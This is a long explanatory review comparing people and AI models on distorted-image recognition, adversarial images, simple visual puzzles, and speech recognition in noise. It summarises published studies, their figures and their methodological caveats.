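For comparison, 19 students each sorted 600 of the pictures in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for high scores. They had practised on other distortions, so these six were new to them too.

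The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6%. For each distortion, the model column shows the highest score among the 18 models with detailed results in the paper. The last row of that column shows the highest overall score achieved by any one of those models.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
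|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each square of a grid with another photo of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and separates the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws everything in short, roughly vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much lighter or darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
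| Geometric shapes | Scatters 150 to 1,000 shapes over the picture | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Scatters 100 to 1,200 scraps of other photos over it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The best model's overall lead of 12 points comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best people averaged 64.0%, and the best model for those three averaged 63.3%. People were clearly ahead on mosaics and barely ahead on glitched pictures. They also beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines, although the best model did better on that distortion overall.

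Comparing the best human results with the best model results slightly favours the models, because the team had dozens of models to choose from but few students. Each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so about six students saw each one, and the 55.2% combines the top results of different people. A larger group would probably have included someone better. People did much better against typical models. ResNet-50, the widely used network from the texture experiments, scored 19.9%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both date from 2024 and newer models may well score higher.

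At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on whatever background is still visible. Blue water between the stickers, for instance, makes "fish" or "boat" a good guess. If so, a model can give the right label without recognising the object. Its higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean it would be better at finding a half-hidden road sign.

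The team also checked whether the distortions had destroyed the information needed to identify the objects. It trained one of the models on some 336,000 other pictures with the same six distortions. The model's accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and on the strongest version from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted images still contained the information, but the model had lacked practice in using it. Such a large gain from practice also supports the suspicion about older tests. People might improve with practice too, but the study did not give them any.

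### Shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency, κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both label it correctly or both get it wrong. They will often agree by chance, especially if both are usually right, so the formula subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. Suppose each is right on 80% of the pictures and they agree on 84% of them:

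Chance agreement: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Error consistency: (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

In this example, both observers are wrong on the same 12% of the pictures, three times the 4% expected by chance. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they share no more mistakes than expected by chance.

On LAION-C, consistency between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text, or 0.15 to 0.45 according to one caption. Older models scored in a similar range on other pictures in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

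The difference in accuracy may explain some of the low values. Suppose a model is right on 95% of pictures and a person on 60%. Even if the person also fails on every picture the model gets wrong, the two are both right or both wrong on only 65% of the pictures. Chance agreement is 59%, so κ can't exceed about 0.15. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore look unlike them on this measure, whatever method it uses. LAION-C also has only one human answer per picture, so it's impossible to check how consistent people are with each other.

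Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made that check with the data from the 2021 tests, in which four people took part in each condition. They first put all the distortions on one scale of difficulty for people, because a blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 have no common unit. They converted each person's accuracy, a, into ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%, and calculated:

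score = (average for distorted pictures − average for clean pictures) / spread for clean pictures

For clean pictures, the converted values averaged 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.28. If everyone got 70% of a distorted set right, the converted value would be 0.85 and the score would be (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. The scores fell into four groups, from nearly undistorted pictures to ones on which people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparison with models, because agreement means little when people are guessing.

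They then compared people with 31 models. People shared more mistakes with each other than with almost any model, and no model came close to the human level overall.

When the distortion was mild, convolutional networks, an older design that builds up its analysis from small neighbouring areas, made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. The order reversed when the distortion was strong, and under strong blur or noise the consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, were the most human-like at both levels.

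Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one observer chose "cat" and the other "boat". Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong label. Under mild distortion, several models matched people's wrong labels almost as often as people matched each other's. Some distorted pictures apparently contain features that mislead people and models in the same way.

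The 31 models are mostly research networks trained on ImageNet, along with versions of CLIP and a similar model, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

### Attacks tried on people for a fraction of a second

The false leads in those pictures arose by accident. Researchers have also tested whether patterns computed to mislead a network can mislead people.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people altered photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random noise. The participants pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The researchers had altered each photograph by adding a pattern computed to fool ten networks at once. They had given some of these networks an extra layer that imitates the blur at the edges of human vision. The pattern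 shifted colour values by up to 32 of 255 steps, which is visible but does not hide the animal.

Any visible pattern makes a picture harder to recognise in such a short time, so as a control the team also added the same patterns upside down. The flipped patterns changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures, whereas the upright ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright patterns, probably by 4 to 9 percentage points. That estimate comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much of the same team that appears to describe the same experiment.

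In another condition, neither button was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, for each of the three pairs of categories, they chose the label that the alteration was designed to produce. Loss of image quality can't explain this preference, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

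The altered pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. In a later test without a time limit, participants mistook cats for dogs or dogs for cats in 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls, in which the pattern was flipped. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the upright pattern may have caused more mistakes simply because it covered more of the important details.

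Extra time may help because the brain can use feedback from later stages of vision to check a first impression, which the networks in the 2018 study could not do. It is also possible that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable, but to different patterns from the ones computed on such networks.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out how a network has misread a picture. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess what those were. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel.

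Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, which was high. When people chose among 48 labels, 88% beat chance, but agreeing with the network on two of the 48 pictures was enough to count. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed by the same method. They reanalysed the data to find the average agreement with the network instead.

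| Task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Pictures resembling television static, choice of eight | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digit, nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photo with a small noisy patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
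| Object with an altered surface, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance at every task, but usually not by much. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half of the pictures. One of these experiments asked people what they saw, without mentioning a machine, and agreement was again about 10%.

Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers people could choose from. In one version, people chose between the network's label and three random ones. In the other, the alternatives were things that might also look like the pattern. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten such pictures, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with plausible ones, with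 chance at 25%. People had mostly been eliminating labels that didn't fit the colours and shapes. The network chose its label with over 99% confidence from 1,000 categories, including all the plausible alternatives.

These experiments are therefore weak evidence that attacks mislead people, because a person can see why a machine might label a blob a bagel without mistaking the blob for one. The photographs with a noisy patch are more relevant to stickers on signs. In some, the patch looked like a small version of the object the network reported, so an attentive person might recognise such a sticker and guess its purpose.

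### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much fainter patterns have any effect on people who can look for as long as they want. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, one version of an omelette photo might carry a pattern computed to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other a pattern computed to make them classify it as a truck. Participants chose which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

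The odd question keeps the omelette itself from determining the answer. If the patterns had no influence, people would pick each version half the time. Asking both questions also rules out a simple preference for the sharper or less damaged picture, since that would lead people to make the same choice both times.

Across 389 participants and patterns with shifts of 2 to 16 steps out of 255, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With shifts of only 2 steps, people chose that version on 52% of trials, a tiny effect but very unlikely to be chance with so many participants. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the patterns made the expected choice on 85.3% of the 2-step trials. Measured from 50%, the effect on the network was about 18 times as large as the effect on people.

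When participants only had to name the object in a single photograph, they made few mistakes, even with the strongest patterns.

When shown both, people more often chose pictures altered with a network that uses self-attention, the mechanism behind vision transformers, than pictures altered with a convolutional network. The self-attention network relied somewhat more on shape, and its patterns tended to follow the edges of objects. People may therefore be more sensitive to an attack if the network behind it uses visual cues more like those people use.

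### Patterns from hardened networks

The effects are much larger when researchers compute the pattern on a network hardened by adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online, showed them animal pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to pick one of nine categories for each picture.

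The researchers focused on perturbations with a total size of at most 30, measured as the square root of the sum of squared shifts in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. Random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising objects, and perturbations of that size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on what people reported. With perturbations of size 30 from a hardened network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

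This is probably because a hardened network ignores faint cues. To change its answer, an attack has to alter features that people use too, such as an animal's face or outline. The researchers also tried blending in part of a real photo from the target category. When the total change to the image was the same size, blending had no measurable effect, so the patterns from the hardened network were much more efficient.

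The changes were not faint, however. Each picture consists of 150,528 numbers, so a total size of 30 corresponds to a typical shift of

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 steps out of 255. The usual limit in tests of hardened networks is 8 or fewer. Still, the altered pictures remained much closer to the originals than two ordinary photographs are to each other, which is typically a distance of about 130.

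Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the result. The effect was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and no visual noise followed the picture to interrupt processing. But 800 milliseconds is too short for a careful look, so the experiment can't show what people would report after studying a picture for a minute.

### What "immune" means

An adversarial example cannot fool people if it is defined as one that people still read correctly. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the original picture. This works for small changes, but it is debatable whether the changes Gaziv and colleagues made fooled people or whether people correctly reported that the picture now looked like a different animal.

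Faint patterns from ordinary networks slightly influence people's choices, and moderate patterns from hardened networks can change what most people report after a short look, so the evidence doesn't show that people are immune. They are still far more resistant than ordinary networks. A change of 2 steps barely affects people, while one of 8 steps reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

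The comparison also favours people, because nobody can carry out a white-box attack on a human brain. Every attack on people so far has been a transfer attack from a network. Changing only the network used to design the pattern raised the effect from almost none to about 90%. Networks that imitate human vision more closely might lead to stronger attacks, so the measured effects are minimum estimates of human vulnerability.

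None of these studies tested road signs. A driver approaching a stop sign normally has several seconds to look, sees it from changing angles and knows where such signs belong, so results from pictures flashed in a lab are weak evidence of whether a pattern could make a driver misread a sign.

### Pictures that only a model can label

An attack can also do the reverse and make a picture unrecognisable to people without changing the network's answer. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searches for an altered picture x′ that meets two conditions:

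D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

The altered picture must differ from the original, x, by more than a minimum distance, ε, whereas an ordinary attack sets a maximum. The network, f, must also still give the correct label, y. The program repeatedly adjusts the picture to raise the network's score for that label, and moves it further from the original whenever it gets too close.

In the main experiment, Borji altered CIFAR-10 pictures using the network ResNet-18, then tested a second network and five people on them. The table shows how often each gave the right label.

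| Minimum size of the change | ResNet-18 | Second network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 8% |

The first column is 100% because the study kept only pictures that ResNet-18 still labelled correctly. The human figures come from a small pilot, and the 8% is one correct answer out of 12. Participants could choose "cannot tell", and did so in 83% of cases at that level. They did about as badly with random noise of the same size. More participants would make the figures more precise but are unlikely to change the basic finding, since the largest changes turn the pictures into coloured noise.

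More surprisingly, the second network still labelled 48.5% of the attacked pictures correctly, though random noise of size 16 reduced its accuracy to 14.5%. The attack had preserved or added cues that this network could use but people could not. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled pictures, in which networks learned from perturbations that people could barely see.

With larger, more detailed photographs from ImageNet, a second network labelled only about 10% of the pictures correctly at a moderate strength and almost none at higher ones. These pictures are readable mainly to the network the attacker used, so they are poor evidence that machines in general see more than people. The sticker and shape pictures in LAION-C are better evidence, because the researchers did not design them for any particular model, and several models still recognised more of them than people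 did.

Adversarial training did not prevent the attack. An adversarially trained network that resisted ordinary attacks on 45% of pictures kept its label on every picture from this attack. Checks based on the network's confidence flagged none of them because the confidence stayed near 100%. A check that compared the network's internal values with those for normal pictures detected all of them, but its detection rate fell to zero when Borji changed the attack to keep those values close to normal as well.

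## Simple visual questions that current models get wrong

The best models now name the object in a distorted photograph about as well as people do, a task that takes a glance or two. They do much worse when the answer depends on searching a picture piece by piece. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the same 85 picture puzzles to three people and six leading multimodal models. The people solved 96.1% on average, taking about half a minute per puzzle. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%.

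The test, ActiveVision, has 17 kinds of puzzle with five pictures each. In some, the solver counts things, such as separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo. In others, the solver traces something, such as a tangled rope or a path through a maze. The rest involve comparing things, such as finding how many scraps of fabric have exactly the same outline as a template. A program first draws each puzzle as plain lines and shapes, so the researchers know the exact answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic photo. The generator could change the answer by adding or dropping a detail, but people's high scores suggest that this rarely happened.

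The models tended to count too few objects, and they missed a larger share in more crowded pictures. When asked to list the differences between two pictures, GPT-5.5 missed every one at its three highest reasoning settings and never reported a false one, which is the same result a model would get by always answering "none". At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 puzzles, and it also solved 2 when given only the questions.

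### Following a rope through a crossing

The models did worst at tracing. Suppose a rope starts at S and passes six lettered tags in the order K, D, R, A, M, T. It crosses itself once, where the stretch between K and D meets the stretch between A and M. The task is to list the tags in order.

The solver follows the rope from S to K and then reaches the crossing, where there are three possible paths. The solver has to look closely at the rope's direction just before the crossing and find the piece that continues it smoothly. That piece leads to D, then R and A, and back to the crossing from the side. This time the smooth continuation leads to M and T.

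A wrong turn the first time through the crossing gives the wrong answer. Turning one way gives K, M, T and skips half the rope, while turning the other way gives K, A, R, D and then leads back to the start. Each of these routes follows real rope, and a description such as "a looped rope with six tags" fits them all. The solver therefore can't work from a summary and has to look at the crossing in the picture again.

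The real puzzles have more crossings, and an answer counts only if the whole list is right. A solver who gets each step right 90% of the time completes six steps in a row in about half of cases:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Most of the models' answers went wrong within the first step or two. If the mistakes had built up gradually, the models would have solved some of the shorter routes. Across 18 runs with different models and reasoning settings, Zhang and colleagues found no complete route in the three kinds of puzzle that ask for an ordered list. The three people got all 45 attempts at these puzzles right.

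### How the choice of questions affects the score

ActiveVision dates from July 2026, and newer models are probably better at tracing lines. In November, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 short questions about pictures, 25 of which required tracing a line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of those 25, and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. These scores are not comparable with ActiveVision's, because the puzzles are different and *HumanSightBench* counted a question as solved if any of three tries was right.

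GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 65.6%, but it solved only 27.5% of the 131 counting questions, and no other model did better on these. One picture contained 106 rings of the same colour as a marked ring, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in three tries. Another picture had a speech bubble with the misspelt word "cirto", which four leading models all read as "grito", Spanish for "shout". They gave the word that fitted the context instead of the letters in the picture, much as a speech recogniser's decoder fills in a likely word.

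The 65.6% doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra gets a third of all easy visual questions wrong. Before the final test, Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer reliably. Suppose someone starts with 10,000 easy questions and keeps only the 500 that an older model gets wrong. A new model also gets 500 of the 10,000 wrong, but only 250 of its errors are on the same questions:

Score on all the questions: 9,500 / 10,000 = 95%

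Score on the questions kept: 250 / 500 = 50%

The new model is exactly as accurate as the old one, which would score 0% on the questions kept. Scores on this smaller set mainly reflect how many errors the two models share.

HumanSightBench's filter may have been milder than this. The paper doesn't report how many questions were removed, which models screened them or what score counted as reliable. If one of the eight models also helped screen the questions, it would be at a disadvantage, because the filter would have removed questions it could answer. Su and colleagues warn that the scores are not estimates of everyday error rates.

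The selection process also favoured people. A question normally stayed in only if three reviewers, who could zoom in and had a minute for each question, all answered it correctly. This almost guarantees that people would score close to 100% on these questions, and the paper reports no separate human score. Some of the questions may also not be easy. Reviewers were supposed to flag any that needed extensive counting, yet the one with 106 rings passed.

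Discarding pictures that models could solve doesn't explain ActiveVision's low scores. A program generated the pictures from fixed settings, and the paper describes no such step. But the team chose kinds of puzzle that it expected to be hard to solve at a glance, so the 10.6% is no better as a measure of everyday errors.

### Right once and right every time

Models scored much higher on another test from November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some about pictures and some in text only. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

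The team also filtered these questions, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A single mistake by the weakest model was therefore enough. The filtering took place in May and June 2026, with models such as GPT-5.5 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by November the best models were newer ones. Both tests describe their questions as easy for people, but the top score was 65.6% with three tries on one test and 98% with one try on the other. The choice of questions probably explains much of that difference, although the newest models tested also differed.

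Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so they wrote three close variants of each original question, changing details such as the wording or the objects. The average for the five best models fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the highest score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. When one success in several tries was enough, all five reached 100%.

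If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The 96% to 98% figure is more useful to someone who asks once and can check the answer, but a company that wants a model to inspect thousands of pictures unsupervised should give more weight to the consistency score.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

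### Moved objects and unstated facts

People don't outscore models on every test of this kind. In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to imagine moving one object in a picture by a stated distance, then answer a question about the new arrangement, such as which objects would be closest to the moved object. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Photos of real tabletops | Computer-generated rooms |
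|---|---|---|
| People | 77.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, lowest reasoning setting | 88.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | 89.9% | 60.2% |
| Guessing | 37.6% | 35.8% |

GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category of question about the real photos. People scored higher on the computer-generated rooms, but that result is based on only 120 answers and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting may be just as good.

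People often answered as if nothing had moved. On questions about real photos, they were right 84% of the time when the move didn't change the answer, but only 68.5% of the time when it did. They also had trouble judging whether two objects were within a certain number of centimetres of each other, and two participants said this felt unnatural. Few people ever need to judge centimetres in a photograph, so the test partly measures a skill that people don't practise. The comparison isn't exact, because people and models answered different samples of the questions. The photos also come from public robot videos that may have been in the models' training data.

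People were far ahead of models on questions about what a picture implies but doesn't show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 such questions about images and silent videos. One asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another why a man stops running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Reviewers had thrown out about 85% of the draft questions, many of them because people might reasonably disagree about the answer, so here too the selection raised people's score.

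Newer versions did not always score much higher. GPT-6 Sol, from the same series as GPT-6 Astra, scored 31.2%, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team then sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. In 41%, it failed to infer something the picture didn't show directly. Only 5% were logic errors, in which the model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion.

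The second group includes errors in which the model missed a decisive visual clue, which made up 21% of the total. These arguably belong with the first group, since the model failed to see something visible. Problems with seeing would then account for about 74% of all errors, close to the 73% in *Humanity's First Exam*. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions and categories.

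### Does looking only once explain the errors?

Zhang and colleagues propose that the models fail because an encoder typically processes the whole picture only once, before the language model starts to reason, whereas people keep moving their eyes. A person looks directly at the place where the rope's strands cross, while the model has only the numbers that the encoder produced for that spot.

Even when a model encodes a picture only once, it can shift its attention from one part of the stored numbers to another as it reasons, which could work somewhat like moving the eyes. But it can't recover a detail that the encoder has lost. ActiveVision's pictures contain many such details. Twenty scattered dots, for instance, form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, and a short description can't preserve all of them.

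If the encoder is the bottleneck, longer reasoning should help little. The results in ActiveVision mostly fit this prediction. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting made each puzzle nearly a hundred times as expensive but increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost.

More reasoning generally helped on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, but not on every kind of question. When Guo and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from high to extra high, its score on questions about what had happened before the moment pictured fell from 64% to 50%. These results fit the explanation, but too little training on such questions could also produce them.

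Looking at the picture again should help a model more than extra reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this by turning three models into agents that could crop and enlarge the picture, write image-analysis programs and look at the results. The table compares each model with and without these tools.

| Solver | All puzzles, no tools | All puzzles, with tools | Tracing, no tools | Tracing, with tools |
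|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 0% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 0% | 40% |
| People | 96.1% | no test | 100% | no test |

The tools helped all three models overall, but GPT-5.5 still solved only one of the 25 tracing puzzles. No agent solved any of the five puzzles that involved counting the separate loops in a tangle. Each puzzle took the agents 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

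The improvement is only weak evidence that looking again helped, because the agents' programs did much of the image analysis. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 without tools but higher with them, which may mean that it writes better image-analysis code. The agents did best on comparisons, where a program can cut out the template and measure how well it fits each candidate.

These programs often failed on realistic pictures. One puzzle showed a network of strands and beads lying on cobblestones and asked how many areas the strands enclosed. For a connected network whose strands meet only at beads, the answer follows from a formula:

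enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer was 10. The agent's program used the right formula, but it confused parts of the network with the cracks between the stones and counted 67 strands and 56 beads, which gave 12.

In a maze, another agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and so connected two openings that had no path between them. The agent checked a picture of the route, wrote that it never crossed a hedge and submitted the wrong answer. Such a check works only if the model can recognize what is in the picture. A person would probably have noticed this mistake at a glance.

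Guo and colleagues gave four models similar tools, which cut their combined errors from 944 to 759. Cases in which a model missed a clue fell from 154 to 110. But the tools made almost no difference to one kind of error, in which a model assumed that two objects overlapping in the picture were lined up in real space. This happened 102 times without tools and 101 times with them. Enlarging a flat picture shows more detail but adds no information about depth. People saw the same flat pictures and presumably inferred the depth from their experience of how such scenes are laid out.

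There is less evidence about resolution. In HumanSightBench, some models received the original pictures and others received resized ones, so the scores don't separate the effect of resizing from differences between the models. Original resolution was clearly not enough on its own, since GPT-5.6 Sol had it and scored 37.2%, while Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max scored 63.9% on resized pictures. On the videos in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, however, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 17.9 points when the model received up to 500 frames instead of 10, probably because the smaller set often missed the decisive moment.

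Training can also produce large gains without extra looks at the picture. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 420,000 questions about computer-generated rooms. Its score on new questions of the same kind rose from 46.9% to 76.3%, above the human average of 64.2%. Its score on real photos, which were not part of this training, rose from 42.7% to 59.6%. The trained model still encoded each picture only once, so much of its earlier weakness came from too little training on such questions, as with the redrawn pictures in LAION-C.

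That result may not carry over to tangled ropes, which require many more separate observations than a question about one moved object. Researchers could test this by training a model on thousands of tracing puzzles, then comparing its performance with only the original encoding and with the option to request new close-ups. If the close-ups made little difference after training, lack of practice would be the better explanation for the errors. A large difference would support the idea that the model needs to go back to the image as it works.

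## Speech recognition in noise, in whispers and under attack

The best speech recognisers now transcribe noisy recordings more accurately than the average listener. But they can still miss most of a whispered sentence, or output a sentence that nobody said.

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with the correct text, counts the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I), and divides the total by the number of words spoken (N):

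word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please send the report to Maria before noon" and the recogniser writes "please send report to Mario before the noon". It has one wrong word, one missing word and one extra word, and the speaker said eight:

(1 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 37.5%

The rate can exceed 100%, because extra words count as errors. It also counts all errors equally, although the error "Mario" means the report goes to the wrong person and the missing "the" does no harm.

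### The same noise for people and recognisers

In 2022, OpenAI compared Whisper with five transcription services, using 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the error rate of the purely human services was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. A service that gave its transcribers computer assistance had an error rate 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's.

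In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested native speakers of British English and speech recognition systems on sentences, some spoken through a face mask, played in steady noise or pub noise. The largest version of Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about equal. People did better than a smaller Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0. According to the University of Zurich's account, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the largest Whisper was trained on more than 500 years of speech, while people reach this level in a few years.

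A more recent comparison, *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), has a clearer winner. Twenty people transcribed English recordings that lasted 11 seconds on average, and they could pause and replay the audio. The signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the background, ranged from −2.5 to 10 decibels (dB), where 0 dB means the two are equally strong. The table gives word error rates converted from the paper's accuracy figures.

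| | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 (Nvidia) | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 3.9% | 29.8% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% |

Typing slips probably account for some of people's errors, but they would affect clean and noisy recordings alike, so they would not explain why noise added 9.5 points to people's error rate and only 2 points to Parakeet's. The participants came from diverse backgrounds, and a group of only native speakers might have done better. The scoring also helped Whisper a little, because the team capped each transcript's error rate at 100%, and Whisper occasionally produces transcripts with much higher rates.

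The two older recognisers nearly matched people on clean speech but fell far behind in noise. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the newer models' lead to training on huge amounts of noisy speech and to their knowledge of language. Noise-removal software helped QuartzNet, but it raised people's error rate to between 18.8% and 31.0% and Whisper's to between 8.6% and 22.1%. This is further evidence for the role of training, because the newer models had probably been trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the distortions that noise removal leaves behind.

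People and recognisers also make different mistakes. In Patman and Chodroff's test, listeners tended to write down fragments of what they had caught, while Whisper tended to complete the sentence with wrong words. Whisper's mistakes are harder for a reader to notice because the sentence looks complete. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) likewise reports that, for non-native speakers, Whisper was at least as accurate as listeners, but its transcripts differed a good deal from theirs, especially in heavy noise.

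Evidence for other languages is thinner. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, mixed Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding a plane. When the noise was 10 dB stronger than the speech, sighted listeners got 60% of the words right, Whisper 55% and blind listeners 85%. These figures need caution because the paper gives the sighted listeners' error rates as 32% and 18% for the test's two sentence types, which can't average to the overall rate of 40%.

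### Echoes, radio links and competing voices

Rooms with echoes still favour people. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, borrowed a measure from hearing clinics, the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener recognises half the words. With German sentences in reverberant rooms, Whisper's threshold was at least 5.9 dB worse than people's, so the speech had to be almost four times as powerful:

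10^(5.9 / 10) ≈ 3.9

Some of this gap may come from people's second ear, because Whisper takes in only a single channel of sound.

*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes tests with speech that had been compressed as it is in radios and phones and had lost bursts of data. People transcribed this speech more accurately than Google's recogniser at every level of damage, and more accurately than Whisper in most comparisons.

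Other people's voices are harder to filter out than a steady hum because they contain the same kinds of sound as the speech the recogniser is meant to follow. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) added a babble of voices to spoken questions, down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, at which the babble is as loud as the question. The study tested multimodal models that took in the sound directly and two-step systems in which Whisper wrote a transcript and a language model answered from the text. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative.

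| System | Clean | Babble at 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, sound directly | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Whisper, then a language model | 88.4% | 85.8% |

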